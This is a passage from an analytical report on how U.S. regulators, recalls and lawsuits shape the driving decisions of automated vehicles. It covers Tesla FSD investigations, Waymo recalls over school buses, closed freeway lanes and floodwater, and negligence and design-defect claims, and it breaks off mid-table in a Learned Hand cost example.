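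In a letter published on 16 June, Senators Edward Markey and Richard Blumenthal asked NHTSA to close the gap (Office of Senator Markey, 2026). They wanted companies to report traffic violations, sudden stops and interference with emergency vehicles, as well as fleet sizes and miles driven. Their immediate concern was Tesla's advertising. Company leaders had called Full Self-Driving (FSD), Tesla's more capable driver assistance system, ten times safer than a human driver. Drawing on a Reuters investigation, the senators argued that Tesla's figures could not support this claim.

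Tesla counts a crash against FSD only if the system was on during the five seconds before impact. If the car does something dangerous and the driver takes over ten seconds before impact, the crash belongs in the federal data but not in Tesla's statistics. Tesla also compared crashes in its own cars that set off airbags with national crashes that required a tow, a broader category that includes many milder collisions. Tesla may receive no data from a crash that destroys the car's communications equipment. The federal reports cannot correct these serious faults in Tesla's safety comparison, because calculating a crash rate requires mileage data, which NHTSA declined to collect.

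The senators also objected that Tesla is the only reporting company that regularly redacts its reports. The order lets a company claim confidentiality only for the software version, whether the car was within its operating scope, and the narrative, so Tesla cannot hide the date or the injuries. Redacting the narrative matters most to anyone trying to understand a driving decision, because that is where the company explains what the car did.

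Lambert (2026), in *A Tesla ran a stop sign and killed a man*, describes a crash in Buena Vista, New Jersey, that killed 82-year-old Stephen Field. Tesla's own data confirmed that driver assistance was on. In November, Hill and Parkinson (2026), in *Tesla Autopilot or FSD engaged in three more fatal crashes*, used the redacted federal records to identify further deaths. Such records can show that the software was on when somebody died, but they contain much less information about why it drove as it did.

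### How a driving habit becomes a defect

NHTSA can act against a car that rolls through stop signs, even though no federal safety standard forbids it, because federal law protects the public against "unreasonable risk" of accidents arising from a vehicle's design, construction or performance. The Standing General Order treats both ADS and driver assistance software as motor vehicle equipment. How the software drives is part of how that equipment performs, so a pattern of unsafe driving can be a defect, just as fading brakes can. The law sets no numerical threshold for unreasonable risk. A breach of state traffic law doesn't by itself prove that a risk is unreasonable, but it helps NHTSA's case because a legislature has already decided that drivers should not take that risk.

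Tesla's rolling stops are the clearest example, because the software did what its engineers intended. The function let cars pass all-way stops at up to 5.6 mph if seven conditions were met. Tesla openly told drivers who chose the "Average" or "Assertive" profile that the car might perform rolling stops. The Drive reported that Twitter users brought this to NHTSA's attention. According to the same article, the conditions protected people only if the car correctly recognised the junction, the speed limits and everyone nearby.

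In January 2022 Tesla decided on the recall ten days after its first meeting with NHTSA about the function. Elon Musk, Tesla's chief executive, said that "there were no safety issues" because the car merely slowed to about 2 mph and continued if the way was clear (Insurance Journal, 2022). NHTSA answered that the ban on selling vehicles with dangerous defects includes deliberate design choices that are unsafe (Insurance Journal, 2022). However, Tesla's letter to owners, *Important Safety Recall*, stated that "a defect, which relates to motor vehicle safety exists" in their cars.

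The recall shows that NHTSA can stop a deliberate trade-off before any known injury, and within days of raising the matter. But the function had been on public roads for 15 months, and it was unusually easy to find because Tesla had named it in a menu and could list the exact conditions under which it worked. If a learned planner picked up the same habit by imitating human drivers, it would have no menu entry revealing the habit and no switch to disable it.

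### Red lights and wrong lanes

In February 2023 Tesla recalled all 362,758 cars with the FSD Beta software. Fortune (2023) reported that the cars could drive straight from turn-only lanes and fail to stop completely, among other faults. On 7 October 2025 NHTSA opened preliminary evaluation PE25012 into similar behaviour, covering an estimated 2,882,566 Teslas. NHTSA's *Traffic safety violations while Full Self Driving ("FSD") is engaged* (2025) lists 58 incidents, with 14 crashes, 23 injuries and no deaths.

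In six of the crashes, a Tesla drove into a junction against a red light and collided with other traffic. At least some of the cars in the red-light incidents had first stopped completely. These cars had presumably recognised the junction, so the fault may lie in how they read the signal or decided to proceed. Other drivers complained that their cars had turned into oncoming lanes or crossed double yellow lines. Several incidents happened at one junction in Joppa, Maryland, where NHTSA understands that Tesla has since dealt with the problem. If Tesla only corrected its map of that junction, the same behaviour could continue elsewhere.

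Of the 58 incidents, 44 involved no crash, so the Standing General Order would not have required Tesla to report them. NHTSA learned of 41 of these through complaints from people who were in the cars. An empty robotaxi has nobody inside to complain, and its owner is often the company that would be under investigation. The complaint system that uncovered most of Tesla's violations may therefore be much less effective for driverless fleets.

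FSD is a driver-assistance system, so Tesla can argue that the human should have intervened. NHTSA accepts that the driver remains responsible, but it is examining whether the car sometimes acts too unexpectedly for a driver to supervise it effectively. A driver who sees the car start to run a red light may have a second to react. The investigators want to know what warning the driver received, how much time the driver had to react, and whether the software displayed the correct signal.

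By 3 December 2025 NHTSA had 62 complaints, 14 reports under the order and four media reports. It then sent Tesla a long list of questions in its *Information Request ID PE25012-01* (2025). For every crash, Tesla had to supply a timeline that began 30 seconds before the first violation and included what the software perceived, what it planned and whether an attentive driver could have prevented the outcome. These questions address a planner's reasoning more directly than anything in the routine crash reports. NHTSA also asked Tesla to list every relevant software change and state whether it would file a recall for each one. If not, Tesla had to give its technical or legal grounds.

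Tesla had until 19 January 2026 to answer NHTSA's request. It told the agency that it still had 8,313 records to check by hand, at about 300 a day, because keyword searches returned many items unrelated to traffic violations. Asianet Newsable also quotes Tesla's complaint that three large requests in quick succession were "unduly burdensome". NHTSA granted five more weeks, according to Carrier Management (2026). A memo from NHTSA (2026) records that Tesla expected to answer the detailed questions for ten incidents a week, so 80 incidents would take eight weeks.

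Electrek (2026) reported that Tesla received another extension, until 9 March, to deliver crash data and video. In March NHTSA (2026) agreed to wait until 13 April for the answers about software changes, and the agency later gave Tesla until 17 April for the crash timelines, almost three months after the original deadline. Tesla could keep changing the software throughout, and nearly three million cars remained eligible to use it, though some delay is understandable when people have to read thousands of records. In September 2026, Claims Journal's *House Democrat Urges US Action Over Sleeping Tesla Drivers* (2026) mentioned the investigation without reporting any finding, upgrade or recall.

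### Crashes in glare and fog

NHTSA has gone further with an investigation into how FSD performs in poor visibility. FSD uses only cameras to detect the road, and Tesla has added a function designed to detect when glare, fog or dust obscures their view and alert the driver. In October 2024 the agency opened preliminary evaluation PE24031 after companies reported four collisions in such conditions. On 18 March 2026 it upgraded the case to an engineering analysis, EA26002, which covers about 3.2 million cars.

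NHTSA's *FSD Collisions in Reduced Roadway Visibility Conditions* (2026) gives the agency's reasons. The agency had identified nine crashes, one of them fatal. In the crashes it reviewed, the software either failed to detect that its view was impaired or gave no alert until just before impact. Tesla's answers revealed more crashes of this kind, in which FSD had also lost track of the vehicle ahead or never detected it.

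Tesla reported the fatal crash of 28 November 2023 under the order on 27 June 2024, seven months later. The deadline runs from the day a company learns of a crash, and NHTSA doesn't say when Tesla learned of this one, so the gap doesn't prove that the report was late. Tesla began work on a better detection function the day after it filed the report. By Tesla's own analysis, the improvement might have made a difference in three of the nine crashes.

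In March 2026 NHTSA still did not know when Tesla had released that improvement or which cars had received it. Tesla had also told the agency that limits in its data and labelling prevented it from identifying crashes consistently, and NHTSA believes some crashes may have gone unreported as a result. The engineering analysis covers Tesla's updates, according to the NHTSA (2026) document that opened it. On 2 July, more than 20 months into the investigation, the agency sent Tesla another set of questions, *Information Request ID EA26002-01* (2026).

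### A repair six months before its recall

By contrast, Waymo fixed the software behind its collisions with gates and chains before it filed a recall. NHTSA opened its investigation on 13 May 2024 and soon cited seven such collisions since December 2022. Waymo already knew of the problem and was working on new software, according to its *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 25E-034* (2025). It released the version that fixed the problem on 7 November 2024 and had installed it in the whole fleet by 26 December. During the investigation, Waymo also told NHTSA about nine more collisions. None of the 16 collisions injured anyone.

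On 1 May 2025 Waymo's safety board decided to recall the old software, which 1,212 vehicles had used. Waymo wrote that it did so "to fulfill relevant regulatory reporting obligations". It owned all the cars, so it had no other owners to notify. It had also already completed the repair, so the recall did not change how the vehicles drove.

The investigation may still have influenced the repair. Waymo had begun the work before NHTSA called, but the open federal inquiry gave it another reason to finish. The filing doesn't show how much that mattered, and it is vague about the fault. Waymo attributed the collisions to how its system detected the barriers "or" how it responded to them, and left the field for the cause blank. An outside engineer can't tell whether Waymo had to improve the car's perception or change what its planner did near a chain. The engineer also can't tell how well the repair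 worked, because Waymo wrote that the new version "significantly reduced" the likelihood of such collisions but gave no rate from before or after the repair.

### Do software updates need recalls?

Musk called the word "recall" anachronistic for an over-the-air update, and he is partly right. The procedure dates from when owners had to bring cars to a garage, and its letters and dealer notices are of little use when a company can reach every vehicle overnight. People who read that a whole robotaxi fleet has been recalled may think the cars are off the road, even though they received new software months ago. Companies also have reason to dislike the word "defect", which plaintiffs may try to use against them in court.

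The industry's stronger argument is that recalls can discourage companies from looking for faults. Developers of automated vehicles change their software constantly, and many changes make some manoeuvre safer. If each improvement implies that the previous version was defective, the company that looks hardest for faults will have the most recalls, while a less careful rival keeps a clean record. Waymo also discussed with NHTSA how to judge the comparative risk of automated vehicles. A company whose cars crash less than human drivers can argue that a few slow collisions with chains do not make the risk unreasonable. But a good overall average can hide one dangerous manoeuvre, as it can under Britain's careful-driver standard.

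Supporters of recalls reply that an update without a recall creates no public record and no duty to show that the problem is fixed. The two cases above support the first point. Waymo's public filing lists which software had the fault, how many cars used it, how many collisions occurred and when the repair reached the fleet. In Tesla's visibility case, federal investigators could not establish when an update had gone out or which cars had received it. NHTSA said it does not ask about software corrections in crash reports because that information belongs in recall filings.

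The duty to prove that a recall remedy works is weaker than its defenders suggest. A company must describe its repair and remains responsible for it afterward, but Waymo could complete the gate recall without publishing a failure rate. NHTSA tests whether the repair works only if it chooses to open a recall query, and it will often need new incidents to justify one. The timing of a recall can also limit what other regulators can do. California's rules allow immediate action against a fleet with an open federal recall, but a company that updates every car before it files the recall may never have one open.

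Much of the industry's complaint is about the term "recall" and the paperwork, and Congress could change both while keeping the public record. It could create a separate category, the "software safety correction", without the letters to owners and notices to dealers, which serve no purpose for a company-owned fleet. In exchange, Congress could require companies to file within days of the update and publish how often the behaviour occurred before and after it. Those figures would have made Waymo's recalls over school buses, closed freeway lanes and flooded roads more informative. It would still be harder to decide which updates count as safety corrections. NHTSA has already raised this question with Tesla by asking the company to justify every relevant change that it does not intend to cover with a recall.

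## Three driving defects from first event to repair

Waymo's recall filings give dates for most of the steps between the first sign of a driving fault and its repair. In autumn 2025 the company's robotaxis moved off while school buses were still loading or unloading children. In 2026 they drove into closed freeway lanes, and one car detected floodwater and drove on. Waymo owns the whole fleet, monitors it and can update every car remotely, so few companies are better placed to catch such faults early. It acted on one of these three faults the same day, but two came back after software updates.

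### Why the cars passed school buses

American drivers must stop for a school bus that has its red lights flashing and its stop arm out, usually in both directions unless the road is divided. Waymo's cars had features designed to avoid delaying "priority vehicles", which include public buses and school buses. These features were sensible, because a robotaxi on a narrow street should usually make room for a bus. According to Waymo's school bus filing with NHTSA, the features caused no trouble of this kind until the software release of 20 August 2025.

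That release changed how the software predicted what other road users intended to do, and Waymo deployed it broadly in mid-September. The software could now treat a car that had stopped for a school bus as blocking the bus, and drive it on to clear the road. A human driver would know from the stop arm that the bus was standing still on purpose. This error could occur without any change to the penalty for passing illegally, as it did with the hypothetical car that passed at 51 points.

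### The first eight weeks

In the first known event, on 22 September, a Waymo vehicle slowed to 5 mph for a school bus, then continued before the bus had retracted its stop arm. Waymo found the event through its own monitoring, and nobody issued a citation.

On the same day in Atlanta, a Waymo approached the right side of a stopped school bus from a side street. It stopped, drove around the front of the bus close to students who were getting off, and then drove along the bus's entire left side, past the stop arm, according to NHTSA's *Waymo AV drives around a stopped school bus* (2025). This may be the same event as the previous one, although the car slowed to 5 mph in that account and stopped in this one. WBHM's *Waymo will recall software after its self-driving cars passed stopped school buses* reports that a local television station, WXIA-TV, aired video of a Waymo driving around a school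 bus that month.

NHTSA opened its investigation, PE25013, on 17 October because of a media report. It had one incident on file, but Waymo's cars were driving about two million miles a week. The agency judged from that figure and its talks with the company that similar earlier incidents were very likely. Waymo later traced 12 citations to the fault, the first from 25 September, which confirmed that the Atlanta event was not isolated.

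Waymo's engineers identified the cause in October while analysing a rise in the rate at which the company's cars passed buses with extended stop arms. The filing doesn't give the day, so they may have found it before or after NHTSA called. On 30 October the company's Field Safety Committee decided to send a correction without waiting for the next regular release. The update reached the first cars on 5 November and the last on 17 November. The new software no longer prioritises avoiding an obstruction over staying stopped for a bus with its lights flashing or its arm out. This is close to a rulebook in which one rule outranks another, but it works only if the car detects a school bus with active signals.

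Testing before release would probably have missed this defect unless it targeted stopped buses. At two million miles a week, the fleet drove roughly 18 million miles between mid-September and 17 November, or about 1.5 million miles for each of the 12 citations. A 50,000-mile test, the minimum for a Californian deployment permit, would have had about a 3% chance of including one such event. Uncited events would raise that figure, but simulating a car waiting behind a stopped bus with the old and new software would have been a much cheaper way to find the change.

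### Austin asks for a pause

Austin's school buses carry cameras that record vehicles passing them illegally. In November the school district wrote to Waymo about 19 such passes by the company's vehicles and asked it to stop driving during student pick-up and drop-off times. On 24 November, a week after the update was complete, the head of NHTSA's defects office emailed Waymo to ask whether it had paused or would pause as the district had requested, whether it had developed a fix, and whether it would file a recall for that fix (Topka, 2025, *School Bus Follow Up Austin*).

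Waymo's Safety Board decided on the recall on 2 December, after reviewing data that included how often human drivers pass school buses improperly. The company announced the decision on 5 December and said that its recent fixes were sufficient and that it would not suspend service in school districts (Axios, *Waymo agrees to software recall to fix illegal school bus passing*, 2025). It filed recall 25E084 on 10 December. The recall covered 3,067 vehicles, all of which already had the update.

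The company justified continuing to operate on the grounds that nobody had been hit. It added in its filing that a car driving past a bus still had all the sensors it uses to detect and avoid people. That lowers the risk, but a bus blocks the view of anyone walking around it, and the Santa Monica collision the following month showed how little time a car may have when a child comes out from behind a large vehicle. The stop arm exists so that a child's safety doesn't depend on a driver's reactions. In one of the Austin events, a Waymo stopped briefly and then moved while a student was crossing, according to Claims Journal's *US Opens Probe into Waymo Vehicles Over School Bus Safety Violations* (2026).

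A pause would also have been expensive, because Waymo would have had to stop driving in much of Austin during the morning rush and again in the afternoon. Buses stop on residential streets all over the city, so avoiding school gates would not have been enough.

NHTSA's *Information Request ID PE25013-1* (2025), sent on 3 December, requested the evidence needed to judge the repair. For each event, Waymo had to explain the car's decision and supply video alongside a rendering of the car's planned path and the movements it had predicted for others. Waymo also had to state how many times each car had encountered a stopped school bus. From that number, the agency could calculate what share of those buses the cars had passed before and after the update. The first question was what part remote assistants played in deciding whether a car could proceed.

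### A wrong answer from Michigan

At about 7:55 a.m. on 12 January 2026, a school bus stopped on East Oltorf Street in Austin to pick up students. The first vehicle to stop for it was an empty Waymo coming the other way. Three human drivers passed the bus in the lane beside the Waymo. The Waymo then sent remote assistance the question "is this a school bus with active signals?" Another human driver passed. An assistant in Novi, Michigan, answered "No", and the Waymo drove past the bus while its stop arms were still out. The car behind the Waymo followed. In the NTSB's preliminary account, six vehicles passed the bus, five of them driven by people, and nobody was hurt.

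This account does not show the fault that Waymo had repaired. The car stopped and stayed stopped, and there is no sign that its software classified it as impeding the bus. The car then sent a person a question that its software should have been able to answer, and the person answered incorrectly. An engineer could reasonably count this as a different defect, but the result was the same for the students boarding the bus, and it happened during the hours when the district had asked Waymo to stay off the roads.

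A stricter design might keep the car stopped while its cameras detect an extended stop arm, whatever the assistant replies. This would have prevented the pass if the cameras had detected the arm with enough confidence, which is doubtful given that the car asked the assistant. But an assistant could then no longer release a car that had mistaken something else for a stop arm.

Two days later a Waymo passed a bus on a special-needs route. The NTSB, which investigates accidents and makes recommendations but cannot order a recall, opened an inquiry on 23 January. It is examining the 12 January event and the similar incidents that the Austin district has reported. It had not determined a probable cause when it published its account in March.

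### Why the Austin counts differ

Published figures for Austin range from 8 to 23. They cover different periods, and some of them count citations rather than events.

| Count | Who counted | What it covers |
|---|---|---|
| 12 | Waymo | Citations it traced to the "impeding" fault, 25 September to 14 November 2025, with no city given |
| 19 | Austin school district | Illegal passes in the letter that NHTSA cited on 24 November 2025 |
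| 20 | Austin school district | Illegal passes known by early January 2026 |
| 23 | Austin school district | Illegal passes documented when the NTSB opened its inquiry |
| 8 | NHTSA | Citations from the Austin district, listed in the recall query of November 2026 |

The district's figures are consistent with a running total. techyes' *Waymo school buses probe*, a repost of news coverage, mentions a further event on 1 December, which would raise the total from 19 to the 20 that Campus Safety's *Waymo Issues Recall After Self-Driving Cars Pass Stopped School Buses* (2026) gave on 6 January. The passes on 12 and 14 January would make 22. Education Week (2026) reported 23, which implies one more event in the same few weeks. Schools in Atlanta recorded six violations, which are not part of Austin's total.

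Waymo counted 12 citations, fewer than the district's 19, partly because it included only those it attributed to one cause. NHTSA's count of eight is harder to explain, but the agency lists those citations separately from the incidents Waymo reported, so the other Austin cases may be in Waymo's confidential count of those incidents.

The dates of the violations matter more than the totals for judging the software update. Austin's school district had recorded most of the 19 violations before the update was complete, so Wilson (2026), in *Waymo under NHTSA recall query for school bus*, can't be right to place them all after it. According to the techyes account, at least five happened after Waymo said it had issued a fix. Those five are weak evidence about the new software, because the update took 12 days to reach every car and some of them may have involved cars that didn't have it yet. The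 events of December and January are better evidence, because by then the whole fleet had the update.

### Did the school bus repair hold?

NHTSA opened a recall query, RQ26006, on 6 November 2026 to assess whether the remedy was adequate and what caused the incidents that followed it. The query covers 2,895 vehicles and replaces the investigation opened 13 months earlier. Bot Mutiny's *NHTSA Says Most Waymo School Bus Incidents It Counted Came After the Software Fix* (2026), a summary of the agency's filing, reports that NHTSA had identified "a large number of reported incidents" and that a majority of them happened after 17 November 2025, the day the update was complete.

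This is bad for Waymo, but a majority of incidents can come after the repair even if the weekly rate fell. The faulty software was widely used for about nine weeks, while the period after the repair had lasted almost a year when the query opened. If there had been 20 incidents in those nine weeks and 25 in the next 30 weeks of school, most would have come after the repair, although the weekly number would have fallen by more than 60%. However, NHTSA had asked for incidents going back three years. If its count includes older ones, the earlier period is much longer than nine weeks and the comparison looks worse for Waymo.

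NHTSA also used a broader definition than the recall did, counting any pass of a bus that was preparing to load, loading or finishing, whatever the reason. Waymo's recall dealt with cars that moved off because their software determined that they were impeding a priority vehicle. Waymo could have fixed that fault and its cars could still have passed buses because of a misread signal or a remote assistant's mistake. A repair that deals with one cause can satisfy the terms of a recall without ensuring that cars wait for the bus, as the public expects.

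Waymo replied that it has made significant improvements and has "received no citations since March". If that is complete, it is encouraging, because Austin's bus cameras were still in place in the spring and after the summer holidays. But a citation requires a camera or a witness, and someone willing to issue it, and the first known event of September 2025 did not lead to one. Waymo's monitoring could provide a better figure, the number of passes the company detects per thousand stopped buses its cars meet. NHTSA asked for the number of encounters in December 2025, but the public summary of its query does not give this rate.

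### Closed freeway lanes in spring 2026

The second fault appeared in Phoenix on 11 April 2026, when a Waymo drove past ramp closure signs into a planned freeway construction zone. Five more did the same on 19 April. The Field Safety Committee began meeting the next day. It restricted freeway driving until the company had taken operational measures to help its cars better identify closures. Waymo's filing doesn't include the date the company learned of the first entry. Restricting freeway driving immediately after that entry would probably have prevented the other five.

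Despite these measures, seven Waymos drove between cones into closed freeway lanes in the San Francisco Bay Area on 18 May. Elliot Slade, a passenger in one of the cars, told reporters that it "started freaking out" as it approached a merge (The Washington Times, 2026). The committee restricted freeway driving again on 19 May, this time until engineers had found and dealt with the root causes.

Waymo did not name the "other freeway hazards" that its software may have prioritized over the closed lanes in the Bay Area. A crowded merge could be one. Closed lanes are usually empty, so a planner that gives most weight to distance from other vehicles may rate the space behind the cones as the safest place on the road, even though workers may be standing there.

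High speed made this trade-off especially poor. Under braking of 6 m/s², a car needs about 70 m to stop from 65 mph and about 10 m from 25 mph. A car that detects a possible work zone can therefore remove most of the danger by slowing down before confirming it. The remedy includes this early slowing.

The Safety Board first discussed the matter on 1 June and asked for more information. On 8 June it decided on recall 26E035, which covered 3,871 vehicles with the fifth-generation ADS. The 17 June version of the NHTSA filing describes the planned repair in general terms. In the 2 July version, Waymo added that it had begun the update on 16 June, resumed freeway driving on 25 June and updated every driverless car by 29 June. The company had improved recognition, changed the order of priorities, improved how cars respond to emergency vehicles in work zones and made more remote assistance available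 to cars entering those zones.

Waymo handled this more cautiously than the school bus fault. It took its cars off freeways within a day of the Bay Area entries and kept them off for more than five weeks. Roads & Bridges' *Why Did Waymo Pull Its Robotaxis Off Highways?* noted that service on surface streets continued. Waymo could therefore pause the dangerous part of its business and keep the rest, but it had no equally convenient way to avoid school buses.

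### The freeway fault returns

Waymo's cars had eight more closed-lane incidents between 1 October and 6 November 2026, and another three on 9 November. Rivers took these figures from the documents for Waymo's second freeway recall, in which the company reported no collisions or injuries. That makes 11 incidents in six weeks, compared with 13 in the spring. All 11 happened after the June update had reached every driverless car.

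The fleet had grown and its freeway mileage isn't public, so the repair may still have reduced the rate per mile. But the June update was meant to prevent cars from entering closed lanes, and by autumn cars with that update or later software were doing so about twice a week. The evidence that this repair failed is stronger than in the school bus case, where at least one later event had a different cause.

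California's DMV restricted the fleet on 11 November, two days after the last three entries, and announced its decision on 17 November. *California bans Waymo on freeways amid "imminent hazard" warning* (Paoletto, 2026) reports the two incidents the department cited. In one, three Waymos entered an active construction closure on Highway 101 near Burlingame. In the other, on Highway 280 in San Francisco, a Waymo tried to get past highway patrol officers who were running a traffic break, in which police cars hold traffic back by driving slowly across the lanes. According to Rivers, this happened one day after the construction entries, and the Waymo moved briefly onto the shoulder before the police blocked it.

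Trying to overtake a police roadblock on the shoulder is a different error from failing to notice cones, but the two may share a cause. The software may have treated the slow police cars as an obstacle with a free path beside them, and the closed lane as free space. If so, in both incidents it gave more weight to open road than to evidence that the road was closed. No public finding establishes this, and the car may instead have failed to recognize what the police were doing.

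Paoletto said the department acted "despite corrective actions and restrictions" already in place. Waymo may still test on California's freeways with a trained specialist in the car. It must prove that its cars can handle construction zones, emergency scenes and other complex conditions before it can carry passengers there again without a specialist. The company also halted freeway trips in other states, which California could not have required.

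In May, Waymo restricted freeway driving the day after seven entries. In the autumn, its driverless cars kept using California's freeways through eight incidents and then three more, until the state stopped them. The autumn incidents were spread over weeks rather than one night, which may have made them easier to treat one by one. But the company had already identified this behaviour as a safety defect, so it had less excuse for waiting than in the spring.

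### The November recalls

Waymo filed two recalls on 19 November. The freeway recall, 26E086, has no final remedy, and for now the company is keeping the cars off freeways. Rivers puts the number of vehicles at 4,488, with fifth- and sixth-generation systems. The Machine Record's *Waymo filed two NHTSA software recalls covering its robotaxis* mentions a press report that gave the figure as 3,871. The June recall had the same number, so the press report probably repeated the older figure, and 4,488 is the better one.

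The other recall concerns how the cars respond to police officers and emergency workers who direct traffic by hand. Claims Journal's *Waymo Recalls Self-Driving Cars Over Closed Freeway Lanes, Manual Traffic Control* (2026) explains that it followed a collision in which a Waymo obeyed an officer's directions until something temporarily blocked its view of the officer. When their view was blocked in this way, the cars could fail to stay stopped. Waymo finished updating the fleet on 6 November, 13 days before it filed the recall.

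When an officer tells a driver to wait, the driver keeps waiting even if a lorry passes between them. Software that relies too much on its current view may treat the order as over once the lorry hides the officer. This resembles the school bus fault, in which the car stops correctly but then moves off when it should still be waiting. A rule that keeps the car in place until someone releases it would prevent both faults, but it needs an exception for when the officer finishes and walks away without waving the last car through.

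### Flooded roads

On 20 April 2026, the day the committee began to discuss the Phoenix freeway entries, an empty Waymo came to a flooded stretch of road with a 40 mph limit. Its software detected water that might be too deep to drive through, and the car slowed but kept going. NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E026* (2026) records that the water was impassable.

The car recognised the danger but responded poorly. Slowing down is a good compromise for many hazards, because a slower car hits less hard and has more time to stop. It helps much less in deep water, which can float a car or carry it away even at low speed. A careful driver might slow down to take a closer look but would stop before reaching the water.

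Waymo left the cause field blank. The fault was limited to faster roads, which suggests that the software may have been balancing the risk of entering the water against the risk of stopping in traffic. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a planner assigns 20 penalty points to stopping on such a road and 200 to losing control in deep water. It will drive on whenever it estimates the probability of deep water at less than 10%, because the expected penalty is then less than 20. "Potentially untraversable" water could easily fall below that threshold. The developer can raise the 200-point penalty, or forbid the car to enter water whose depth it cannot judge, in which case it will sometimes stop for a puddle.

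Waymo first narrowed the fleet's operating scope that same day, using weather-related controls and map changes to exclude times and places with a higher risk of flooding on faster roads. The Safety Board decided on a recall four days later, and the company filed it on 6 May for 3,791 vehicles with fifth- and sixth-generation systems.

These limits can suspend service on a road, or across a wider area, when the weather makes flooding likely, but they don't change how the software responds to deep water. If a water main bursts on a dry day, or a storm is worse than forecast, a car could still reach deep water and fail to stop. Waymo called the limits an interim remedy and was still developing the final one. In a letter acknowledging the recall, NHTSA (2026) told the company to file an amended report describing the final remedy.

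Even so, a crude restriction on the first day was the right response, although Waymo lost some trips in bad weather. By the same reasoning, a pause at school pick-up times in autumn 2025 would have protected children while Waymo found out whether its update worked, although it would have lost many more trips.

### Who found what, and how fast

Waymo had the most information about all three faults. Its monitoring detected the first known school bus event, its engineers found the cause, and its committees reviewed the freeway and flood events. In the flood case, the company restricted its cars before any outside body is known to have acted.

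Austin's school district found that the school bus problem continued after the update. It had cameras on its buses and staff who counted the violations, and it kept reporting them after Waymo had called its fixes sufficient. The press made the Atlanta event public, which led to the federal investigation. Passengers and other drivers supplied accounts and video of the freeway incidents.

Regulators discovered little themselves, but they could demand answers. NHTSA established that most of the school bus incidents it had identified came after the repair, though it took almost a year to open a query on that basis. California's DMV restricted the fleet two days after the last construction entries, but by then the fault had been recurring for up to six weeks.

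The table counts days from the first known event in each case, but the faults may be older. The freeway and flood recalls both cover software going back to March 2022, so cars may have been capable of these mistakes for four years before Waymo noticed one. The school bus fault had existed for about a month.

| Step | School buses (from 22 September 2025) | Closed freeway lanes (from 11 April 2026) | Flooded roads (from 20 April 2026) |
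|---|---|---|---|
| Waymo reviews the event or finds the cause | Day 9 to 38 (cause found in October) | Day 9 | Day 0 |
| Waymo restricts driving | No pause near schools | Day 9 at the earliest, again on day 38 | Day 0 |
| Outside body acts | Day 3 (first citation), day 25 (federal investigation) | Day 214 (California's restriction) | None in the recall filing |
| Software update | Day 44 to 56 | Day 66 to 79 | No final update in the recall filing |
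| Waymo decides on a recall | Day 71 | Day 58 | Day 4 |
| Behaviour recurs after a repair | Day 70 (Austin district), day 112 (NTSB) | Day 37 after the first measures, from day 173 after the update | None in the recall filing |

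## Negligence and product defect claims

A lawsuit for damages normally starts with an injury, so it usually influences the design of planning software only after someone has been hurt. No injuries came to light when Waymo's cars passed school buses, entered closed freeway lanes or encountered floodwater, so the public had little to sue over. When a case does go ahead, lawyers can uncover a great deal by questioning engineers under oath and obtaining internal records, and a jury can then award damages for a single bad decision.

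### How a lawsuit could change a planner

Courts in injury cases order companies to pay money and hardly ever tell them how to write software, so these cases affect how cars drive indirectly. An injured person needs a lawyer, who needs evidence that the software caused the injury. After the company settles or loses, its lawyers or insurers estimate what similar claims will cost. If managers decide that a more cautious planner would be cheaper, engineers raise a weight, add a constraint or retrain the network with a larger penalty.

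A company can also make its planner more cautious because it expects to be sued. This is the effect economists most hope for, but it is hard to observe because prevented crashes don't produce court records.

Under US evidence rules, a plaintiff generally can't use a later safety improvement to prove that the earlier design was defective. This removes one reason for a company to delay making its cars drive more cautiously after a crash.

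### A left turn taken too soon

In a hypothetical crash, an empty robotaxi waits to turn left across oncoming traffic at a junction with no green arrow. A motorcyclist 90 m away is approaching at 20 m/s and will arrive in 4.5 seconds, but the robotaxi needs 5 seconds to clear the junction. Its planner predicts that the rider will slow down, so the robotaxi turns. The rider keeps the same speed and hits the side of the car.

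To win a negligence claim, the rider must prove that the defendant owed a duty of care, failed to take reasonable care and so caused the injury. Glassbrook, Northey and Milligan (2019), in *A Practical Guide to the Law of Driverless Cars*, note that the duty is rarely disputed in Britain, because courts have long accepted that drivers owe one to other road users. A human driver who made this turn would almost certainly lose. A robotaxi can't be careless in the legal sense, so the rider has to prove that the company was. For example, its engineers may have seen in simulation that the planner accepted short gaps and released it anyway. If they had tested it thoroughly and found no problem, the rider could lose, even though no careful driver would have turned.

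A design defect claim concerns the product itself, regardless of how careful its maker was. Unlike a manufacturing defect, such as a cracked brake disc in one car, a design defect is present in every car of that design. The whole fleet runs the same planning software, so a hasty left turn is a design issue. *Brief of the Chamber of Commerce of the United States of America* (2026), which supports Tesla in a Florida case, describes the two tests that Florida courts use for design defects.

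Under the consumer-expectations test, a product is defective if it performs less safely than an ordinary consumer would expect in intended or foreseeable use. Most people expect a robotaxi to wait for a motorcycle, so the rider has a good case. The case would be weaker if the rider had been speeding and the gap had looked large.

Under the risk-utility test, the rider must show that a reasonable alternative design would have reduced the foreseeable risk, and that the product was not reasonably safe without it. The rider's expert might propose a planner that turns only when oncoming traffic is at least 7 seconds away. The company could answer that its cars would then block busy junctions and that impatient drivers would swerve around them. The jury would weigh delay against danger, much as the engineers did. If the planner is learned, the expert would have to retrain the network or add a separate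 check, because there is no single threshold to raise from 5 seconds to 7. She would then have to show that the new version waits for the motorcycle without causing other crashes.

Florida courts judge a design by the technical knowledge available when the product was made. This rule works for a car whose design is fixed when it leaves the factory, but a robotaxi built in 2024 may be running software released last week, and courts would have to decide which date applies.

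A failure-to-warn claim alleges that the maker did not tell people about a foreseeable danger that was not obvious. A warning could hardly have prevented the left-turn crash, because the motorcyclist would never have read it and the car was empty. Warnings matter more for driver assistance, where a person who knows that the software misjudges gaps can brake. They are also the cheapest remedy, since adding a sentence to a manual costs far less than building a planner that waits for larger gaps.

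Punitive damages are awarded on top of compensation to punish the defendant and deter others. Florida requires clear and convincing evidence of intentional misconduct or gross negligence. For carmakers, its courts have described the standard as reckless disregard for life "equivalent to manslaughter". Misjudging one gap in traffic would not meet it, but an email in which a manager accepted more left-turn crashes in return for shorter trips might. This gives companies a reason not to write down their trade-offs, even though a good safety case depends on their doing so.

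### Judge Hand's test and a riskier merge

In 1947 the American judge Learned Hand had to decide whether a barge owner should have kept someone on board a barge that broke loose. He compared three quantities: the burden of the precaution ($B$), the probability of harm without it ($P$) and the size of the loss ($L$). A precaution is due when

$$B < P\,L.$$

A hypothetical robotaxi fleet drives 200 million miles a year. A gentler way of merging would prevent one $10 million loss per 100 million miles, or two a year. It would also delay trips, costing the company $12 million in lost business. The company expects to pay for only 40% of the losses its cars cause.

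| | Per year | Per mile |
|---|---|---|
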